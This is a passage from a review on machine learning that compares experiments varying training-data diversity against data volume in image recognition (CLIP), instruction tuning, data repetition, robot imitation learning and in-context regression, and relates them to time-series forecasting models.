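Few forecasting experiments vary data diversity while holding volume fixed, and the cleanest ones use simulated systems. Researchers have run similar experiments with images, language and robots, where diversity may mean the number of drawing styles, written tasks or kitchens. Others have trained small transformers on artificial problems, where they can set the number of tasks exactly.

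### Recognising images zero-shot

CLIP is an image recognition model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images. It classifies an image zero-shot by comparing it with a short description of each possible class, such as "a photo of a dog", and choosing the closest match. It loses less accuracy on unfamiliar images than most earlier models do. On ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the standard ImageNet benchmark, most earlier models score about 12 percentage points lower than on the original, while CLIP scores about 6 points lower.

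Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, considered five explanations: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions, the descriptions used at test time and the loss function. They measured effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on unfamiliar images beyond what its accuracy on ordinary ones would predict:

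$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{unfamiliar}}(f) - \beta\left(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\right)$$

The function *β* describes the usual relation between the two accuracies for models trained on ImageNet. Suppose it maps 75% to 63% and 80% to 68%. A model that scores 75% and 69% has an effective robustness of 6 points. If training on more images of the same kind raised another model's scores from 75% and 63% to 80% and 68%, that model would recognise unfamiliar images better, but its effective robustness would stay at zero.

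Fang and colleagues ruled out the number of images as a cause of effective robustness by citing two earlier studies, in which random subsampling changed a model's accuracy but not its effective robustness. More training images could still reduce the error on unfamiliar images, and forecasting studies measure error rather than effective robustness.

To test the effect of the captions, they recovered the original text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs and trained two kinds of model on the same images, one with captions and one with class labels. The two kinds were about equally robust. They then used YFCC-15M, a set of 14.8 million captioned images on which CLIP does show extra robustness. A network trained on the images alone, then fine-tuned on 1.7 million labels extracted from the captions, scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on unfamiliar images. CLIP trained on all the captions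 scored 37.9% and 19.9%, with similar effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP is robust because its training images are more diverse. Their experiments support the claim that the robustness comes from the training images, but they did not measure diversity. YFCC and ImageNet also differ in how people selected the images, and one may contain more images that resemble the test images, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of diversity from the effect of the type of image.

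Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, varied diversity directly. They trained CLIP models on photographs combined with up to five other styles (clip art, infographics, paintings, quick doodles and sketches), keeping the training sets comparable in size. The table shows accuracy on the same test sketches:

| Training images | Accuracy on sketches |
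|---|---|
| Mostly photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of some wrong answer options | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of classes that are not answer options | 36.9% |
| All styles, including sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

Adding images in four other styles, none of them sketches, closed about 43% of the gap between the first row and the last. Adding sketches of some of the classes that were wrong answers lowered accuracy slightly. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut, treating every sketch as one of those classes. Accuracy improved when the added sketches showed unrelated classes, which supports this explanation.

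The choice of styles mattered as well as their number. Some added styles helped much more than others, and a few slightly lowered accuracy on the test style. Clip art and paintings are probably closer to sketches than photographs are, so part of the gain on sketches may come from which styles were added, not just how many. Even with all the styles in training, the model recognised only 1.7% of doodles from classes it had not trained on as doodles, compared with 50.7% from classes it had.

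These experiments also suggest that captions may matter after all. Kempf and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on the same mixtures of styles. More variety made the classifiers more robust, but CLIP was still more robust than they were, which Kempf and colleagues attribute to the richness of captions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) also links robustness to language, because 14 of the 15 models with the highest accuracy on unfamiliar images combined vision with language. That comparison is weaker evidence, since the models also differ in their training images.

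### Recognising images after fine-tuning

In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) concluded nearly the opposite, that the quantity of data matters most and most kinds of diversity matter little. They pretrained standard image networks on ImageNet or on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of living things. They then fine-tuned the networks on 129,809 wildlife-camera pictures of 182 species and tested them on pictures from cameras in other places.

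The study kept the total at 60,000 ImageNet images and varied the number of classes and the number of images per class. One version had 100 classes with 600 images each. Quadrupling either number at the expense of the other gave the same effective robustness, and the result was the same with 300,000 images. Another test kept 16 broad classes and drew the images for each from 4, 8 or 12 narrower ones, which also made no difference. Pretraining on about 600,000 images of inanimate objects worked as well as pretraining on about 600,000 images of animals, although the final task contained only animals.

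The number of pretraining images did affect robustness. Pretraining on 5,000 images did not improve it, but pretraining on 25,000, about a fifth as many as in the fine-tuning set, clearly did, and larger samples improved it further. More detailed labels also helped. Merging ImageNet's 1,000 labels into 232 lowered robustness slightly, and merging them into 17 lowered it noticeably.

Ramanujan and colleagues and Fang and colleagues can both be right, because they changed different things. A quarter of ImageNet's classes still contains photographs with many backgrounds, angles and kinds of lighting, so removing classes leaves much of the visual variety in place. Fang and colleagues replaced the whole collection of images. Ramanujan and colleagues also found a large effect when they changed the kind of image. With 150,000 images, computer-generated fractals gave much less robustness than photographs,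 while realistic pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion gave about as much. At 1 million images, the Stable Diffusion pictures fell slightly behind photographs.

Fine-tuning is the other main difference. Zero-shot CLIP uses only what it learned in pretraining, while the wildlife networks were also trained on 130,000 labelled pictures from the target task, which can make up for a narrow pretraining set. Ramanujan and colleagues also fine-tuned, on the wildlife pictures, several CLIP models that had been pretrained on 15 million to 400 million images. All of them had about the effective robustness expected from ImageNet pretraining, without CLIP's usual advantage.

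That result also limits the claim about quantity, since 400 million images gave no more effective robustness than ImageNet's 1.28 million. The benefit of volume had apparently levelled off, and it may be particular to this task, because Ramanujan and colleagues point out that pretraining gives no extra effective robustness on some other datasets.

For forecasting, this suggests that the value of a diverse corpus depends on how people will use the model. A company that can fine-tune on its own large dataset may need less varied pretraining data than one that must forecast zero-shot.

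### Written tasks and repeated text

Language models learn to follow instructions by training on many written tasks. In *Super-NaturalInstructions*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) collected 1,616 such tasks, including question answering and grammar correction. They fine-tuned a model with 3 billion parameters on up to 757 English tasks and tested it on 119 tasks from categories kept out of training. For each test task, the model received a definition and two worked examples.

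The study varied the number of tasks and the number of examples per task separately. The score, which measures overlap with a reference answer, rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of tasks doubled. Extra examples stopped helping at 64 per task. A smaller model trained on all 757 tasks scored 48.0, almost matching the 48.4 of a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 128 tasks. About six times as many tasks could therefore make up for a smaller network.

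Adding tasks probably also added examples, so the test did not hold data volume fixed. But the model gained nothing from more than 64 examples per task, so volume is unlikely to explain why more tasks helped.

Later work on language has focused on repetition. A fixed training budget can cover a large dataset once or a smaller one several times. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) cites a 2023 result that up to about four passes through a dataset are as effective as training on new data, but further passes help less and less. It also warns that a data mix that works well in a small trial may be a poor choice for the full run, because the full run can repeat the same text more often. If 10 billion tokens of good text make up 10% of the mix, a trial run of 100 billion tokens processes that text once, but a full run of 1 trillion tokens processes it ten times.

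Balanced sampling of time series could have the same problem, because it repeats rare patterns more often. The TimeMoE model retrained on BLAST had less than a fifth of the original's training budget. With the full budget, each rare window would appear more than five times as often, and the gain from balancing might shrink.

*Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) measured the cost of repetition at a fixed budget. If high-quality text from one domain makes up a share *ρ* of the training tokens and the model processes it *e* times, the unique part is

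$$\alpha = \frac{\rho}{e}$$

With *ρ* at 20%, making four passes over the text means that unique text equals only 5% of the budget. In both domains tested, more unique text gave a lower validation loss, but the penalty for repetition differed between them. A safe number of passes for one kind of data may therefore be too many for another.

Fine-tuning can reverse this result. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained two language models on long worked solutions for a fixed number of updates. The models scored higher on tests of competition mathematics and advanced science when they trained on fewer solutions, repeated more often. One possible reason is that they already had most of the necessary knowledge from pretraining and mainly had to learn how to lay out a long argument. The studies also used different measures, with the pretraining study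 using loss on held-out text and this one using correct answers.

These repetition experiments all vary the number of distinct examples. They show when more unique data is worth having, but they do not test whether that data should come from more domains.

### Rooms, tasks and operators in robot training

Robot data are expensive because a person usually has to demonstrate each movement. The review *Physical AI* (2026) reports that controlled studies of scaling are still rare, but their most consistent finding is that diversity matters more than volume.

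In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected more than 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and trained a separate robot controller for each task. They varied the number of environments, objects and demonstrations for two tasks, pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its pad. Testers then scored each controller from 0 to 1 in places or with objects that were not in its training data.

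The shortfall from a perfect score fell roughly as a power law in the number of environments and objects. More environments helped even when the total number of demonstrations stayed constant. Performance levelled off at 50 demonstrations per environment-object pair, whether there were 8, 16 or 32 pairs.

Lin and colleagues then collected 50 demonstrations in each of 32 environments for two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger. Across all four tasks, the controllers succeeded in 85% to 92.5% of trials in new environments with new objects.

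The controllers used a visual network already trained on a large collection of images, and thirty-two environments would not have been enough without it. On the pouring task, the score was 0.90 with this network and 0.03 when Lin and colleagues trained the same design from scratch. Much of the variety needed to cope with an unfamiliar room therefore came from those images, which the count of environments leaves out.

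Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, compared several kinds of diversity. Their main corpus has over 1 million demonstrations by one type of two-armed robot. They drew three samples, each a tenth of the corpus, and pretrained the same model on each. They then fine-tuned each resulting model on the same data for four tasks, including folding shorts and making a sandwich.

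| Pretraining data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.28 |
| A tenth, from a few settings | 0.33 |
| A tenth, from the most relevant tasks | 0.36 |
| A tenth, spread over every task | 0.46 |
| 250,000 demonstrations | 0.53 |
| All 1 million demonstrations | 0.58 |

Spreading the sample over every task, rather than taking it from a few settings, raised the score by 0.13. Using the whole corpus raised it by a further 0.12. In this experiment, diversity raised the score about as much as a tenfold increase in volume, and volume still helped once the data were diverse.

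The sample of relevant tasks also allows a rare comparison between breadth and closeness to the target at equal volume. In that sample, 71.1% of the demonstrations contained skills that the test tasks needed, compared with 59.2% in the sample spread across all tasks, yet the broader sample scored 0.10 higher. However, Shi and colleagues judged relevance by skill names, which could be as poor a guide to similarity as domain labels are for time series.

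They also concluded that variety of scenes matters more than variety of skills. In tests with new objects and surroundings, the broad sample beat the one from a few settings by 0.13 and the one from a few tasks by 0.08. But they had picked those few tasks for their relevance to the test, so the 0.08 gap may understate the effect of having fewer skills.

Variety among robots was not essential. Shi and colleagues compared a model pretrained on the single-robot corpus with one pretrained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection from 22 types of robot. After fine-tuning, the single-robot model averaged 0.43 on a real robot of a type new to it, while the multi-robot model averaged 0.38. In one simulated test, the multi-robot model was slightly ahead with 125 demonstrations per task, level with 250 and behind with more. The two corpora also differ in quality and content, so the comparison does not show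 that a variety of robots is harmful.

Variety among the people demonstrating could do harm. Two operators may move a robot's hand along the same path at different speeds, so the model trains on nearly the same camera images with conflicting movements as the correct answer. Shi and colleagues trained a small network to predict the typical speed in each situation and used it to adjust the demonstrations, while keeping differences in the path. The average score rose from 0.46 to 0.53, the same as with 2.5 times as much pretraining data.

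This kind of variety probably harms forecasting models less. The history of a series usually shows how fast it changes, so a model can distinguish a fast cycle from a slow one before forecasting it.

Not every robot experiment favours diversity. *MolmoB0T* (2026) trained robots on simulated demonstrations. With the environments and object types held fixed, more demonstrations steadily improved the robots' ability to pick things up. More environments had little effect. Raising the number of object types from 10 to 100, while keeping 50,000 demonstrations, helped in simulation but not in the real world, where the test used only six objects with five trials each.

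The disagreement with Lin and colleagues may come from how varied the smallest training sets were. Theirs had a single real environment, whereas each simulated environment in *MolmoB0T* contains several rooms, so even a few simulated environments could have supplied most of the useful visual variety.

*GE-Act 2.0* (2026) also reports gains from larger corpora. On one robot, the zero-shot success rate rose from 13.4% to 31.1% across four corpus sizes and was still climbing at 30,000 hours of data. But the runs did not use equal computing power, and a larger corpus may also contain more skills and scenes, so the result is ambiguous in the same way as a scaling curve for real time series.

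### A threshold in small transformers

In most of the experiments so far, more data from the same sources helps or does nothing, but it can make small transformers worse on new tasks. Like zero-shot forecasters, these transformers have to work out a rule from examples in their input without further training, which researchers call in-context learning.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, built their experiment from linear regression problems:

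1. They drew *M* random vectors of eight numbers. Each vector *w* is one task.
2. For each training sequence, a program picked a task, drew 16 random inputs *x* and computed the outputs *y* = *w*·*x* plus noise.
3. The transformer predicted each output from the pairs that came before it.
4. After training, they tested it on sequences from newly drawn vectors.

Every model in the main comparison trained on 128 million sequences, so raising *M* meant fewer sequences per task. With 16,384 tasks, each had about 7,800 sequences, and with 32,768, about 3,900.

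A model can solve the training problems in two ways. One is to memorise the training tasks and use those that best fit the examples in the input. With noise variance *σ*², the best estimate of this kind is a weighted average of the training vectors:

$$\hat w = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i w_i, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w_i \cdot x_j)^2\right)$$

The other is ridge regression, which estimates the vector from the examples alone and works for any task:

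$$\hat w = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y$$

Here the rows of *X* are the inputs in the examples and *y* lists their outputs. Suppose each task is a single number, the training tasks are 1 and 3, the noise variance is 0.25 and the new task is 5. The examples are the pairs (1, 5) and (2, 10). The memorising method estimates the new task as 3, the nearer of its two stored tasks, and predicts 9 for an input of 3. Ridge regression estimates it as 25/5.25 = 4.76 and predicts 14.3, close to the correct 15.

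With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like the memorising method and did poorly on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew at a fixed data volume, their error on new tasks fell smoothly towards that of ridge regression.

The threshold appeared when Raventós and colleagues added more sequences without adding tasks. With 1,024 to 16,384 tasks, more data moved the models away from ridge regression and towards memorisation. With 32,768 or more, it moved them closer to ridge regression, even though they still trained on a limited set of tasks. Extra data therefore changed from harmful to helpful for new tasks, whereas on a smooth curve low diversity would only have made it less useful.

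The threshold varies with the experimental setup. It was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks for a smaller transformer, and it roughly doubled each time the number of dimensions doubled, from 8 to 16 and then to 32. Enlarging the small transformer raised the threshold, probably because a larger network can memorise more tasks. Weight decay, a training penalty on large parameters, lowered the threshold but also made predictions worse.

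Later studies have found the shift in other settings. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports a consistent move from memorising to generalising as task diversity increases, including a task about drawing balls from urns. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) mathematically derives a similar pattern, in which the test loss rises during training when there are few tasks and falls throughout when there are many.

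*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) kept the total at 1.2 million prompts and raised the number of tasks from 24 to 192, which cut the prompts per task from 50,000 to 6,250. The gap between familiar and new tasks narrowed for both kinds of learner in the study. One of them improved on new tasks but got worse on the training tasks. The attractor explanation predicts the same trade-off for chaotic systems, where repeated trajectories should mainly help with familiar systems.

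In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) explain why the change can be sudden. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols from *K* Markov chains, random processes in which the chance of the next symbol depends only on the current one. A network can predict a new chain by finding earlier occurrences of the current symbol and averaging what followed them. It can also identify which training chain produced the sequence and use that chain's stored probabilities.

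These two methods use different circuits in the network, which compete during training. The circuit that predicts better early on gains more influence and receives larger updates, so a small lead grows. At about 94 chains, training runs that differed only in their random starting point split into two groups. Some developed the look-back circuit early, and others still lacked it when training ended. Slowing the growth of this circuit roughly doubled the threshold, and speeding up memorisation raised it tenfold.

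Gibson and colleagues estimate a second threshold at about 7,000 chains, beyond which the network lacks the capacity to memorise them all. Between 94 and 7,000 chains, a network first predicts new chains well but loses this ability as training continues, so longer training can undo the benefit of a diverse corpus.

The spread of the training tasks matters as well as their number. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) placed regression tasks on a sphere and trained transformers on a cap around one pole. The networks solved tasks near the opposite pole only when the cap reached about 120 degrees from its centre, regardless of the number of dimensions. A cap of 90 degrees covers half the sphere, so training on half was not enough. This agrees with the theoretical result that training tasks must cover the features a new task might need.

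### How the designs compare

The experiments that count sources and examples separately mostly agree with the results for chaotic systems, where extra trajectories from the same systems soon added little. Extra examples stopped helping at about 50 demonstrations per environment and object for robots, and at 64 examples per task for written tasks. These units are not comparable, but new sources continued to help in each case.

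The image results also agree with the time-series results that more types of data do not always help. Adding a drawing style can lower accuracy on another style, and removing the noise from a generator improved some forecasts of business series. Neither field has found a label that reliably identifies useful training data. Training on images of animals was no better than training on images of objects for recognising wildlife, and Ehrig and colleagues found that the electricity data closest to road traffic gave the worst traffic forecasts.

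The results conflict most clearly between the fixed-volume tests on chaotic systems, where more systems lowered the error, and those on ImageNet, where more classes made no difference to effective robustness. Fine-tuning is only part of the explanation, because Shi and colleagues also fine-tuned their robots and still found a large benefit from diversity. The measure probably matters too, because effective robustness excludes any improvement that raises accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar images together, whereas the robot scores and forecast errors include it. More classes could therefore have improved accuracy without changing the result that Ramanujan and colleagues report.

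The starting level of diversity explains other differences. In the filtering experiment, most of the benefit came from the early doublings of the number of systems, so an experiment that started with 10,000 systems would have shown little benefit from adding more. *MolmoB0T* similarly found little benefit from adding more environments when each already contained several rooms.

No forecasting experiment has shown a threshold like the one in regression, but researchers have not yet run the right test for one. The fixed-volume curve for chaotic systems is smooth, as it was for regression. To find a threshold, researchers would have to add trajectories at several levels of diversity and check whether the zero-shot error ever rises. Fan and colleagues added them only to a corpus that was already diverse, where they helped. Repeating the test with 164 systems would be more informative. Fei and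 colleagues found that zero-shot error rose as Olivia's corpus grew, but the mix of data may have changed at the same time.

Even if forecasting has a threshold, the values found for regression would not apply, because they depend on the network and the problem. A real corpus such as LOTSA could fall above or below the threshold, depending on whether each dataset or each series counts as a task.
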